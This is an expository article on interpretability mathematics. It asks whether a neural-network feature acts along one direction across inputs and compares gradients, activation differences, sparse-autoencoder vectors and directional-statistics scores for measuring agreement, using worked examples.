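# Measuring whether a neural network feature acts along a single direction across different inputs

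## Features, directions and gradients

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, look among the numbers for features, which are quantities that track something a person would recognise, such as whether a sentence is in French or a photograph shows a dog. They commonly describe a feature as a direction. On this view, the numbers for a French sentence differ from those for its English translation by a shift that points the same way whatever the sentence is about.

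If the shift associated with French points the same way on every input, one vector estimated from a few dozen examples can detect French, or push the network towards French, on any text. If the shift differs between legal prose and song lyrics, a vector estimated from contracts will be of little use on lyrics. One can check this by collecting the direction on many inputs and computing how well the directions agree. The result depends on how one defines "direction", a word the literature uses for several different objects.

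### The basic quantities

An activation, written $h$ below, is the vector of numbers that a network produces at one layer for a given input. A language model works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and has a separate activation for each token position at each layer.

A feature is a function $f$ that takes an activation $h$ and returns a single number $f(h)$. It may be part of the network, like a neuron, or it may be a probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train separately on stored activations to predict a label. The simplest feature is a weighted sum plus a constant, $f(h) = w\cdot h + b$, where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are fixed.

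The gradient $\nabla f(h)$ is the vector of partial derivatives of $f$ at $h$. A small step $v$ changes the feature by about $\nabla f(h)\cdot v$, so among all small steps of a given length, the step along the gradient raises the feature most. The gradient of the weighted sum equals $w$ at every activation, but for most other functions the gradient varies between activations.

An activation difference is the activation on an input with some property minus the activation on a matched input without it. Unlike a gradient, it does not require a function to differentiate. Two activation differences, or two gradients, can be compared by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

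Many of the features that researchers now study come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, for example, trained autoencoders with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 dictionary entries on activations of 768 and 2,304 coordinates. In the standard design, entry $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$ and a decoder vector $d_i$, and

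$$f_i(h) = \max(0,\; e_i\cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i + c,$$

where $b_i$ and $c$ are constants. Training penalises the gap between $\hat h$ and $h$, and also the size of the $f_i$, which leaves most of them at zero on any one input.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. The usual method, described in *AutoLexSteer* (2026), averages the activations over prompts that show a concept and subtracts the average over prompts that do not. It then multiplies the difference $\delta$ by a strength $\alpha$ and adds it to the activations $h$ during a run: $h' = h + \alpha\delta$. Features found by sparse autoencoders can also be used for steering. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the best-known case, in which researchers at Anthropic set a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature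 of Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum. When a user asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis, the general claim behind these methods, is that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in the space of activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with making the term popular, and counts 612 papers that used it by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The idea is older. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". There was early doubt about how widely this regularity held, because GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on the usual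 test but under 30% on a larger one.

The hypothesis is false if it is meant to cover all features. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. Limiting the hypothesis to "some features" makes it nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be treated as a feature it doesn't cover. They propose stating the claim for one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset at a time. The claim should specify how the feature is defined, because the definition can change the result. Nanda and colleagues studied a model trained on records of the board game Othello, and their linear probes told black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Relabelling the stones as "mine" and "yours" raised the accuracy to 99%.

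"Linear" has more than one meaning, even for a single feature. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as "not one hypothesis but a family". Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, separate three claims that other authors often merge. Two of the claims concern counterfactual pairs, which are inputs that differ in one concept, such as the number 2 or 3, and match in everything else. Here, $h$ and $h'$ denote the activations of such a pair.

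- Linear separability: some plane has every activation with the property on one side and every activation without it on the other.
- Directional linearity: there is a fixed vector $v$ such that $h' - h = \alpha v$ for every pair, where the amount $\alpha$ may change from pair to pair.
- Additive linearity: there is a fixed vector $v$ such that $h' - h = v$ for every pair.

Additive linearity is directional linearity with $\alpha = 1$ throughout. Two classes can be separable without either property. For example, suppose one pair goes from $(0,0)$ to $(1,5)$ and another from $(0,10)$ to $(1,3)$. The vertical line through 0.5 separates the two classes perfectly, but the differences, $(1,5)$ and $(1,-7)$, have a cosine of −0.94, so the same change of concept moves the activation in nearly opposite directions. A probe in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reaches an AUC of 1.000, the best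 possible score for telling two conditions apart. This shows that a separating plane exists, but not whether the pairs share a direction.

Additive linearity doesn't imply linear separability either. Suppose one pair on a number line goes from 0 to 1 and another from 1.5 to 2.5. Both move by exactly +1, so additive linearity holds, but the classes interleave and no threshold separates them. Sonthalia and colleagues' directional definition also allows $\alpha$ to be any real number, including a negative one, so a concept that pushes some activations forward along $v$ and others backward still qualifies, even though the signed cosine between a forward and a backward shift is negative.

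Chris Olah drew a related distinction in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He wrote that the original wording of the hypothesis had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that features combine by addition and that a feature's representation scales with its strength. He considered linearity much the deeper property. A feature with several dimensions can also be linear in this sense, so a representation can be linear without each feature having a single direction.

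### Three questions about one direction

Even if the claim is that a feature acts along a single vector in varying amounts, it still matters which vector is meant, because "the feature acts along a single direction" could answer any of three separate questions.

An activation difference vector measures how the activation moves when a property of the input changes, but it also includes the effects of any other differences between the two inputs. As *AutoLexSteer* points out, contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary or answer format as well as in the target concept.

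The gradient of $f$ with respect to the activation is the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the feature fastest. It can be computed from a single input, but it can point in a direction in which no real change of input ever moves the activation.

Which change to the activation produces a feature's effect on the output depends on everything the network computes after the chosen layer. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of vision-language models, reports that linear probes often find features that are not causally relevant to the model. The study therefore also added vectors to the activations and looked for changes in the captions. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether a representation forms and whether later computation uses it.

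There is one place where the output question has a fixed answer by construction. A language model ends with a matrix that holds one vector $u$ per token; the dot product $h\cdot u$ is the token's score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At that final layer the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "queen" and "king" works out as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h\cdot(u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}),$$

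so the direction that favours "queen" over "king" is the same for every input. Park, Choe and Veitch built on this in 2024. They showed that a shared direction for the pairs, a linear probe and a steering vector can be brought under one account, provided one measures angles with a suitably chosen inner product. Lee and colleagues stress that the result covers the last layer only, whereas most experiments find probes and steering at their best in the middle of the network. There, nothing forces the three answers to coincide.

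### How far apart the answers can lie

A theoretical result from February 2026 shows how large the gap can get. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, assume that an activation is a sum $h = \sum_i z_i a_i$. Here $z_i$ is the amount of property $i$ in the text and $a_i$ is a fixed representation vector. They also assume that a fixed probe vector $b_i$ recovers each amount, so that $b_i\cdot h \approx z_i$. (What they call a feature is $z_i$, a fact about the text. The matching function of the activation is $f_i(h) = b_i\cdot h$, whose gradient is $b_i$ everywhere.) Substituting the sum into the probe gives

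$$b_i\cdot h = \sum_j z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j),$$

and this returns $z_i$ if $b_i\cdot a_i$ is close to 1 and $b_i\cdot a_j$ is close to 0 for every other property $j$. The probe vector has to avoid the *other* representation vectors. It need not point along its own.

Garg and colleagues draw a picture with two properties, "cat" and "happy". As a numerical example, let $a_{\text{cat}} = (1,0)$ and $a_{\text{happy}} = (10,1)$. The probe vectors that recover the amount of each property exactly are $b_{\text{cat}} = (1,-10)$ and $b_{\text{happy}} = (0,1)$. On every input, adding a cat to the text moves the activation $h$ by $(1,0)$, while the cat reading $b_{\text{cat}}\cdot h$ rises fastest along $(1,-10)$. A score of agreement across inputs would be perfect for both the differences and the gradients, yet the two directions are 84 degrees apart. They differ because $a_{\text{happy}}$ is nearly parallel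 to $a_{\text{cat}}$, and $b_{\text{cat}}$ must be perpendicular to $a_{\text{happy}}$ so that happiness doesn't affect the cat reading.

The effect of an intervention depends on which of the two vectors it uses. Adding $(1,0)$ raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the happy reading unchanged. A step a tenth as long along $(1,-10)$ raises the cat reading by the same amount, but also lowers the happy reading by about 0.1. If the model's score for the next word "purr" depends only on the second coordinate of $h$, adding $(1,0)$ does not change that score, even though the probe still detects cats without error.

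With more dimensions the angle can come as close to 90 degrees as one likes. The construction in the paper starts from unit vectors $c_1,\dots,c_m$, $a^*$ and $b^*$, all nearly perpendicular to one another, and sets

$$a_i = c_i + \lambda a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda b^*.$$

Because $a^*$ and $b^*$ are nearly perpendicular, the shared parts contribute almost nothing to $b_i\cdot a_j$. The product is approximately $c_i\cdot c_j$, which is 1 when $i=j$ and close to 0 otherwise, so the probes work. But each vector has a squared length of about $1+\lambda^2$, so the cosine between $a_i$ and $b_i$ is about $1/(1+\lambda^2)$. With $\lambda = 10$ that is 0.01, while the representation vectors of *different* properties have a cosine of 0.99 with one another.

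This proof shows that such arrangements can exist, but not that they occur in trained models. They also require long vectors, each about ten units long at $\lambda = 10$. Garg and colleagues prove that if no representation or probe vector is longer than $\gamma$ and the probes err by less than $\epsilon$, the cosine between $a_i$ and $b_i$ is at least $(1-\epsilon)/\gamma^2$. This lower bound is 0.79 for $\gamma = 1.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, and it approaches 1 as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and $\epsilon$ approaches 0.

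Evidence from trained models suggests a gap between detecting a concept and producing it. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found that the coordinates that help detect a concept are nearly disjoint from those that make it appear in the output. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* also uses separate vectors for the detection and intervention directions.

### The two vectors of a sparse autoencoder feature

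In every sparse autoencoder, the encoder vector $e_i$ likewise serves as the probe vector and the decoder vector $d_i$ as the representation vector. Garg and colleagues say this has caused some confusion over which is the feature's "true" direction, and in their account a feature has both. Brzozowski and Chung note that in practice people use the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to steer.

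Brzozowski and Chung also define an alignment score, the dot product $e_i\cdot d_i$. In autoencoders for three language models, the scores formed two clusters, one of well-aligned features near 1 and one near 0. The score correlated at 0.65 with a measure of whether a second, larger autoencoder rediscovers the feature, and at 0.32 with how well an automatic judge could interpret the feature. They conjecture that features with scores near or below zero are artefacts of training. Because the score is a dot product and not a cosine, two vectors can score 1 without being parallel. If $b_{\text{cat}}$ and $a_{\text{cat}}$ from the example above were an encoder and a decoder, they would score exactly 1 at an angle of 84 degrees.

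Encoder–decoder alignment and alignment across inputs are different measurements. Encoder–decoder alignment compares two vectors that are fixed after training, so one can compute it from the weights without running the model. Alignment across inputs compares the direction a feature takes on one input with the direction it takes on another. The formula for $f_i$ gives an autoencoder feature the gradient $e_i$ on every input where the feature is active, so its gradients at that layer agree perfectly even if its encoder and decoder are perpendicular. Comparing gradients across inputs can be informative when one takes them with respect to an earlier layer, or when $f$ does not have this simple form.

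### What parallel gradients imply

Suppose a feature $f$ is differentiable on a convex region, meaning one that contains the segment between any two of its points. Suppose also that its gradient lies along the same line everywhere in the region, so that $\nabla f(h) = c(h)\,a$, where $a$ is a fixed non-zero vector and $c(h)$ is a number that may vary with $h$. Then $f$ depends on $h$ only through $a\cdot h$.

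To prove it, take two points $h$ and $h'$ in the region with $a\cdot h = a\cdot h'$, and walk from one to the other along $p(t) = h + t(h'-h)$, with $t$ going from 0 to 1. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{dt} f(p(t)) = \nabla f(p(t))\cdot(h'-h) = c(p(t))\; a\cdot(h'-h) = 0.$$

So $f$ is constant along the segment, and $f(h) = f(h')$. Any two points with the same value of $a\cdot h$ therefore have the same value of $f$, which means $f(h) = g(a\cdot h)$ for some function $g$ of one variable. Conversely, if $f(h) = g(a\cdot h)$ with $g$ differentiable, the gradient of $f$ is $g'(a\cdot h)\,a$, which is parallel to $a$ or zero.

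Without convexity, a feature's gradients can all lie along one direction even though the feature doesn't depend only on position along that direction. For example, suppose the plane is cut along the upper half of the vertical axis, and $f$ is $h_2^2$ in the upper right quarter and 0 everywhere else. Every gradient is vertical or zero, but at height 1 the feature is 0 on the left of the cut and 1 on the right. A probe assigns a value to every vector in the space, so its domain has no such gaps, but an experimenter sees its gradient only at the sampled activations.

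Because the function $g$ can have any shape, a feature that acts along one direction need not be linear. For example, let $f(h) = \sigma(a\cdot h)$ with $a = (2,1)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that turns a probe's weighted sum into a probability. The gradient is $(0.50, 0.25)$ at $(0,0)$ and about $(0.09, 0.045)$ at $(1,1)$. The second gradient is less than a fifth as long as the first, but their cosine is exactly 1, so the feature passes the test of acting along a single direction. It is still far from linear, since a step from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ raises it by 0.45 and the same step again raises it by 0.045. The square $f(h) = (a\cdot h)^2$ also meets the condition of the theorem, but its gradient reverses when $a\cdot h$ changes sign, so two gradients from opposite sides of $a\cdot h = 0$ have a cosine of −1.

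The distance from the origin, $f(h) = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2}$, does not act along a single direction. Its gradient at any point other than the origin is $h$ divided by its length, a unit vector pointing outwards. The gradient is $(0.6, 0.8)$ at $(3,4)$ and $(0.8,-0.6)$ at $(4,-3)$, and the cosine between them is 0. At $(-3,-4)$ the gradient is the reverse of that at $(3,4)$. No single vector $a$ fits all three. But the gradient turns by less than six degrees between $(10,0)$ and $(10,1)$, so an experimenter whose inputs all fell in that neighbourhood would measure a cosine of 0.995.

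## Combining many directions into one score

Three gradients, like those of the distance function at $(3,4)$, $(4,-3)$ and $(-3,-4)$, give three pairwise cosines, which are easy to compare by eye. Two hundred inputs give 19,900, so a researcher has to reduce them to one or two numbers. The formulas for doing this differ mainly in how they treat a vector's sign and length, and short identities connect them.

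Let $v_i$ be the vector that gives the feature's direction on input $i$, either an activation difference or a gradient, for $n$ inputs. Dividing each vector by its length gives the unit vectors $u_i = v_i/|v_i|$. Inputs with $v_i = 0$ have no direction and must be left out. For example, the gradient of an autoencoder feature is zero on inputs where the feature is inactive. As a small running example, the distance function gives $u_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$, $u_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$ and $u_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$.

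### Signed scores

The most direct score is the mean pairwise cosine, the average cosine similarity over all distinct pairs:

$$\bar c = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} u_i\cdot u_j.$$

In the running example the three cosines are 0, −1 and 0, so $\bar c = -1/3$.

One can also average the vectors first and look at the result. This approach comes from directional statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with data such as compass bearings. Kulkarni (2026), in *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres*, introduces it with a ship that records headings of 1° and 359°. Both are almost due north, but their ordinary average is 180°, due south. Averaging the two unit vectors instead gives an arrow that points north. The length of the average arrow is the resultant length:

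$$m = \frac1n\sum_i u_i, \qquad R = |m|.$$

$R$ is 1 if all the vectors are identical and 0 if they cancel. Kulkarni finds $R = 0.94$ for 24 hourly wind directions at JFK Airport on a day in January 2013 when the wind came mostly from the north. *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (2025) computes the same quantity for the token vectors of language models.

When $R$ is not zero, the average direction is $\mu = m/R$. Beran (2025), in *Cartesian Statistics on Spheres*, derives it as the unit vector with the smallest mean squared distance to the data. The mean cosine between the individual vectors and this average direction is

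$$\frac1n\sum_i u_i\cdot\mu = m\cdot\mu = \frac{m\cdot m}{R} = R,$$

so "mean cosine to the average direction" and "resultant length" are two names for one number. When $R = 0$ there is no average direction, and Kulkarni warns that software should not silently report one.

To connect $R$ with the mean pairwise cosine, expand the squared length of the sum of the vectors:

$$n^2R^2 = \Big|\sum_i u_i\Big|^2 = \sum_i |u_i|^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} u_i\cdot u_j = n + n(n-1)\,\bar c,$$

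and therefore

$$\bar c = \frac{nR^2 - 1}{n-1}.$$

The sum of the three vectors in the running example is $(0.8,-0.6)$, which has length 1, so $R = 1/3$ and the formula gives the correct value, $-1/3$. For the 24 wind directions it gives 0.88. Anyone who knows $n$ can convert either score into the other, so reporting both adds no information. For large $n$, $\bar c \approx R^2$, so a resultant length of 0.5 and a mean pairwise cosine of 0.25 describe the same level of agreement. A reader who compares the two numbers without converting them will think one feature is twice as consistent as the other.

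Neuroscientists use the same conversion when they ask whether a neuron fires at a consistent phase of a brain rhythm, where each spike gives a unit vector on a circle. *Striatal cholinergic interneuron membrane voltage tracks locomotor rhythms in mice* computes $(nR^2-1)/(n-1)$ from the resultant length. *Ripples reflect a spectrum of synchronous spiking activity* instead takes the dot products of all pairs, removes the diagonal, where each vector meets itself, and averages the rest. The diagonal matters when $n$ is small. Twenty-five mutually perpendicular vectors have a mean pairwise cosine of 0, but $R = 0.2$, because each vector contributes to the average that it is compared with. (A leave-one-out score, which compares each vector with the mean of the others, also avoids this.)

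The identity also saves computation. Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020), in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, used it to sum dot products over pairs of gradients in time proportional to $n$. The plain mean cosine can be computed just as fast by scaling every vector to unit length before applying the identity, although they remarked that it appeared to need time proportional to $n^2$. Similarly, for two separate sets of inputs, the mean cosine over all pairs with one vector from each set is the dot product of the two sets' averages after every vector is scaled to unit length, as *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) notes.

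Centring the vectors being compared, a common preprocessing step that subtracts their average from each one, makes these scores meaningless. The centred vectors sum to zero, so the expansion above forces the off-diagonal terms to a fixed negative total. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if the centred vectors have equal lengths, their mean pairwise cosine is exactly $-1/(n-1)$, whatever their arrangement. The paper withdraws evidence from an earlier report by the same team for this reason. Centring the *activations* does not affect activation differences, because any vector common to both activations cancels in the subtraction. It can, however, change cosines between the activations themselves. *IsoScore* (2021) shows that the average cosine between raw activations depends heavily on the mean of the data, and the entries of the mean vector for GPT-2, an early language model,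 ranged from about −32 to 198.

### Unsigned scores

In the running example $u_1$ and $u_3$ are exact opposites. They lower $\bar c$ and $R$, although both lie on the same line through the origin. Kulkarni's example of data where only the line matters is a nerve fibre in a brain scan. The software that estimates the fibre's orientation may return $x$ or $-x$, and the difference has no anatomical meaning. Squaring the cosines removes the sign, which gives the mean squared cosine:

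$$\bar q = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}(u_i\cdot u_j)^2.$$

The unsigned counterpart of the average vector is the average of the matrices $u_iu_i^\top$,

$$M = \frac1n\sum_i u_i u_i^\top,$$

which stays the same if any $u_i$ changes sign. For a unit vector $a$, the number $a^\top M a = \frac1n\sum_i (a\cdot u_i)^2$ is the mean squared cosine between the data and the axis through $a$. The largest eigenvalue of $M$, written $\lambda_1$, is the highest value that any axis achieves, and its eigenvector is that best axis. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so $\lambda_1 = 1$ means that every vector lies on one line. Beran's measures of spread show the parallel between the two kinds of score: $2(1-R)$ for directions and $2(1-\lambda_1)$ for axes.

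The largest eigenvalue is always at least $R^2$. To see this when $R$ is not zero, try the average direction $\mu$ as the axis, and use the fact that the mean of some squares is at least the square of their mean:

$$\lambda_1 \;\ge\; \frac1n\sum_i(\mu\cdot u_i)^2 \;\ge\; \Big(\frac1n\sum_i \mu\cdot u_i\Big)^2 = R^2.$$

When $R = 0$, there is nothing to prove. In the running example, two of the three vectors lie on one axis and the third is perpendicular to it, so $\lambda_1 = 2/3$, while $R^2 = 1/9$.

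The other eigenvalues describe how the vectors spread beyond the best axis. A common summary is the participation ratio, or effective number of directions:

$$PR = \frac{(\sum_k\lambda_k)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}.$$

The second form holds because the eigenvalues of $M$ add up to 1. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a soft count of the non-zero eigenvalues. If $K$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is $K$. Adding a very small eigenvalue hardly changes the ratio but increases the rank of the matrix by one.

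For unit vectors the participation ratio contains the same information as the mean squared cosine. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is the trace of $M^2$, which one can write out in terms of the vectors:

$$\sum_k\lambda_k^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(u_i\cdot u_j)^2 = \frac{1+(n-1)\bar q}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad PR = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar q}.$$

For large $n$, the participation ratio is close to $1/\bar q$ unless $\bar q$ is tiny. The running example has $\bar q = 1/3$ and a participation ratio of 1.8. The ratio always lies between $1/\lambda_1$ and $1/\lambda_1^2$, because $\lambda_1^2 \le \sum_k\lambda_k^2 \le \lambda_1$.

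Jin, Garneau and Fletcher (2022), in *Feature Gradient Flow for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, use a squared cosine to compare gradients. They trained a network to predict from CT scans whether a head or neck cancer would spread, and wanted to know whether it relied on properties that a doctor would recognise. At each scan they took the gradient of the network's output and the gradient of a property such as the tumour's extent, both with respect to the image, and squared the cosine between them. They squared it because they cared only whether the two gradients lay along the same line, not which way each one pointed. (Their score compares two functions at one input, while an alignment score compares one function at two inputs, but the formula is the same.)

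The average over the test scans was 0.038 for tumour extent and 0.0000036 for a random feature. Squaring makes agreement look weaker than an ordinary cosine would. The square root of 0.038 is 0.19, the cosine of about 79 degrees. For the same reason, $\lambda_1$ is comparable with $R^2$, and $\sqrt{\lambda_1}$ with $R$.

Jin and colleagues extend the score to several properties by computing the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the properties' gradients. For their three properties together, this share was 0.12. The eigenvalues of $M$ give a similar measure, since $\lambda_1+\lambda_2$ is the average share of squared length that lies in the best-fitting plane.

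### Vectors that keep their lengths

All the scores so far give every input the same weight. If one averages the original vectors instead, the result is

$$\bar v = \frac1n\sum_i |v_i|\,u_i,$$

in which each direction counts in proportion to its length. In the matrix $\frac1n\sum_i v_iv_i^\top$, which for gradients is called the gradient outer product matrix, each direction counts in proportion to its squared length.

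If vectors are not rescaled to unit length, a few long ones can outweigh all the others. Suppose nine vectors equal $(1,0)$ and a tenth equals $(0,20)$. The average of the unit vectors has length $R = 0.91$ and points about 6 degrees away from the nine. The average of the original vectors is $(0.9, 2)$, which points 66 degrees away from the nine, and their outer product matrix has 98% of its total along the tenth vector. Length ratios of about this size occur in practice. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) found that text activations were about 19 times as long as image activations in one model that handles both, and about 3 times as long in another. It rescaled every activation to unit length before comparing the two kinds, because otherwise the text would have dominated.

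A steering vector is usually the average of the original differences, so its direction depends on their lengths. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports a score similar to $R$, the mean cosine between each activation difference and the steering vector. Each cosine ignores the length of the individual difference, but the lengths still affect the score through the steering vector's direction. If $w$ is the unit vector along $\bar v$, the score equals $m\cdot w$, which is at most $R$ and equals $R$ only if $\bar v$ points along the average direction $\mu$. For the ten vectors above, the score is 0.46, half the resultant length.

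Some scores keep the lengths on purpose. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, and Mehta and colleagues both asked whether the training examples of a network pull its weights in similar directions. Their gradients are those of the training loss with respect to the weights, but the formulas apply to any vectors. Chatterjee and Zielinski's measure of coherence, written $C$ here, and Mehta and colleagues' measure $\Omega$ are

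$$C = \frac{|\bar v|^2}{\frac1n\sum_i|v_i|^2}, \qquad \Omega = \frac{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}v_i\cdot v_j}{\big(\frac1n\sum_i|v_i|\big)^2}.$$

For unit vectors, $C$ is $R^2$ and $\Omega$ is the mean pairwise cosine. For other vectors, differences in length lower both scores, as differences in direction do. The two gradients of the sigmoid feature, $(0.50, 0.25)$ and about $(0.09, 0.045)$, are parallel, but $C$ is only 0.67 and $\Omega$ is 0.52.

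Mehta and colleagues kept the lengths because a plain cosine weights examples with tiny and large gradients equally, which they considered a loss of valuable information. Kulkarni gives a similar warning about medical data, where a weak and a strong response to a treatment may show the same pattern but mean very different things. The directions of very short vectors may also be mostly noise. But if the question is only whether a feature keeps its direction, the score should not drop because the feature is stronger on some inputs than on others. Unit vectors suit that question better, provided the lengths are reported too.

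### Three cases

Three artificial sets of directions show how much a single score can hide. In each of them $n$ is large.

(a) *Opposite directions.* Half the vectors are $v$ and half are $-v$, where $v$ has unit length. The vectors cancel, so the signed scores show no agreement, with $R = 0$ and a mean pairwise cosine close to 0. The unsigned scores show perfect agreement because $M = vv^\top$, whose largest eigenvalue is 1.

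(b) *Two perpendicular axes.* Half the vectors are $(1,0)$ and half are $(0,1)$. About half of all pairs come from the same group and have a cosine of 1. The other pairs have a cosine of 0, so the mean is 0.5. The average vector is $(0.5,0.5)$, which gives $R = 0.71$. The matrix $M$ is diagonal with entries 0.5 and 0.5, so both eigenvalues are 0.5.

(c) *One shared direction plus noise.* Each vector is $u_i = (s+\varepsilon_i)/\sqrt2$, where $s$ is a fixed unit vector and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random unit vector in a space of $D$ dimensions perpendicular to $s$. The shared part and the noise are equally long. Since $s$ is perpendicular to all the noise,

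$$u_i\cdot u_j = \frac{1+\varepsilon_i\cdot\varepsilon_j}{2}.$$

Each vector combines the shared direction $s$ and an independent random noise direction in equal parts. In many dimensions, the noise directions are nearly perpendicular to each other and to $s$, so almost every pair of vectors has a cosine near 0.5. The noise averages out of the mean vector, leaving $s/\sqrt2$ and again $R = 0.71$. In $M$, the shared direction has an eigenvalue of 0.5, and the noise spreads the remaining 0.5 evenly across $D$ dimensions, contributing $1/(2D)$ to each.

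The table gives the scores in the limit of large $n$, with $D = 1{,}000$ in case (c).

| | (a) Opposite directions | (b) Two axes | (c) Shared direction plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resultant length $R$ | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Mean pairwise cosine | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second eigenvalue | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Mean squared cosine | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Participation ratio | 1 | 2 | 4 |
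| Pairwise cosines | half at 1, half at −1 | half at 1, half at 0 | nearly all within 0.05 of 0.5 |

Cases (b) and (c) have the same $R$, mean pairwise cosine and largest eigenvalue, but the features are very different. In (b) the feature has two directions, each exact on half the inputs, and the average direction lies at 45 degrees to both and matches no input. In (c) there is one common direction, and no second direction improves the fit noticeably. The second eigenvalue differs between the cases by a factor of a thousand. The histogram of pairwise cosines also differs, with two spikes in (b) and a single narrow peak in (c). A histogram of cosines with the *average direction* would not distinguish the cases, because that cosine is 0.71 for every vector in both. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* plots both pairwise cosines and cosines with the steering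 vector, and only the pairwise plot could distinguish (b) from (c).

Chatterjee and Zielinski work through a small version of case (c) with four gradients, proportional to $(1,0,0,0,0,1)$, $(0,1,0,0,0,1)$, $(0,0,1,0,0,1)$ and $(0,0,0,1,0,1)$. Each has one coordinate of its own and one that all four share, so every pair has a cosine of 0.5. Because there are only four vectors, $C = R^2 = 5/8$ rather than 1/2, and putting $n = 4$ and $R^2 = 5/8$ into the identity recovers the pairwise cosine of 0.5. Chatterjee and Zielinski multiply $C$ by $n$ to get 2.5, the number of examples that a training step for one example helps on average, counting that example fully and each of the other three as half.

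The participation ratio also separates (b) from (c), but "effective number of directions" is a misleading name for it in case (c), where the 4 in the last column does not correspond to four distinct directions. The shared direction contributes $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to the sum of squared eigenvalues and the thousand noise dimensions contribute almost nothing, so the ratio is about 4 however many dimensions the noise fills. An alternative measure, the effective rank, is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that it is never smaller than the participation ratio. The two are equal when all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal, as in case (b), where both are 2. In case (c) the effective rank is $2\sqrt D$, or about 63, because entropy gives more weight to a long tail of small eigenvalues.

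Centring changes the participation ratio too. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how varied language models' answers are, computes the ratio on centred vectors and notes that it then measures the shape of the spread and not the shared mean direction. In case (b), centring puts all the vectors on the line between the two groups, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1. In case (c), centring removes the shared direction and leaves only noise, which raises the ratio from 4 to about 1,000. The centred ratio would thus rank the feature with two directions as the simpler one, so the uncentred ratio is the relevant one for measuring agreement between directions.

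### Choosing a score and reporting it

Steering needs a signed score because adding $-v$ to an activation has roughly the opposite effect of adding $v$, at least for small steps. In case (a), one fixed steering vector would push the feature the wrong way on half the inputs, even though $\lambda_1 = 1$. Activation differences and gradients also have a meaningful sign, so a signed score is the natural default for both.

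An unsigned score is right when the sign is arbitrary, as it is for the eigenvectors that software returns, or when the question is about an axis, such as whether a function depends on its input only through $a\cdot h$. For example, the gradient of $(a\cdot h)^2$ reverses when $a\cdot h$ changes sign. A sample balanced between the two sides therefore reproduces case (a), and only the unsigned score shows that the function depends on one combination of coordinates.

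For activation differences, the choice of score corresponds to the definitions of linearity that Sonthalia and colleagues distinguish. If no difference is zero, $C = 1$ exactly when all the differences are identical (additive linearity), $R = 1$ exactly when they are positive multiples of one vector, and $\lambda_1 = 1$ exactly when they are multiples of one vector with either sign (directional linearity). A researcher who finds $R$ well below 1 can check $C$ and $\lambda_1$ to see what has failed.

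If you compute both a signed and an unsigned score, you can also tell how often the direction flips. If all the vectors lie on one line and a fraction $p$ of them point forwards, then $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $R = |2p-1|$. With 80% pointing forwards, $R$ is 0.6 and the mean pairwise cosine is about 0.36. If a paper reported only these signed scores, readers could easily mistake the flips for noise in the direction.

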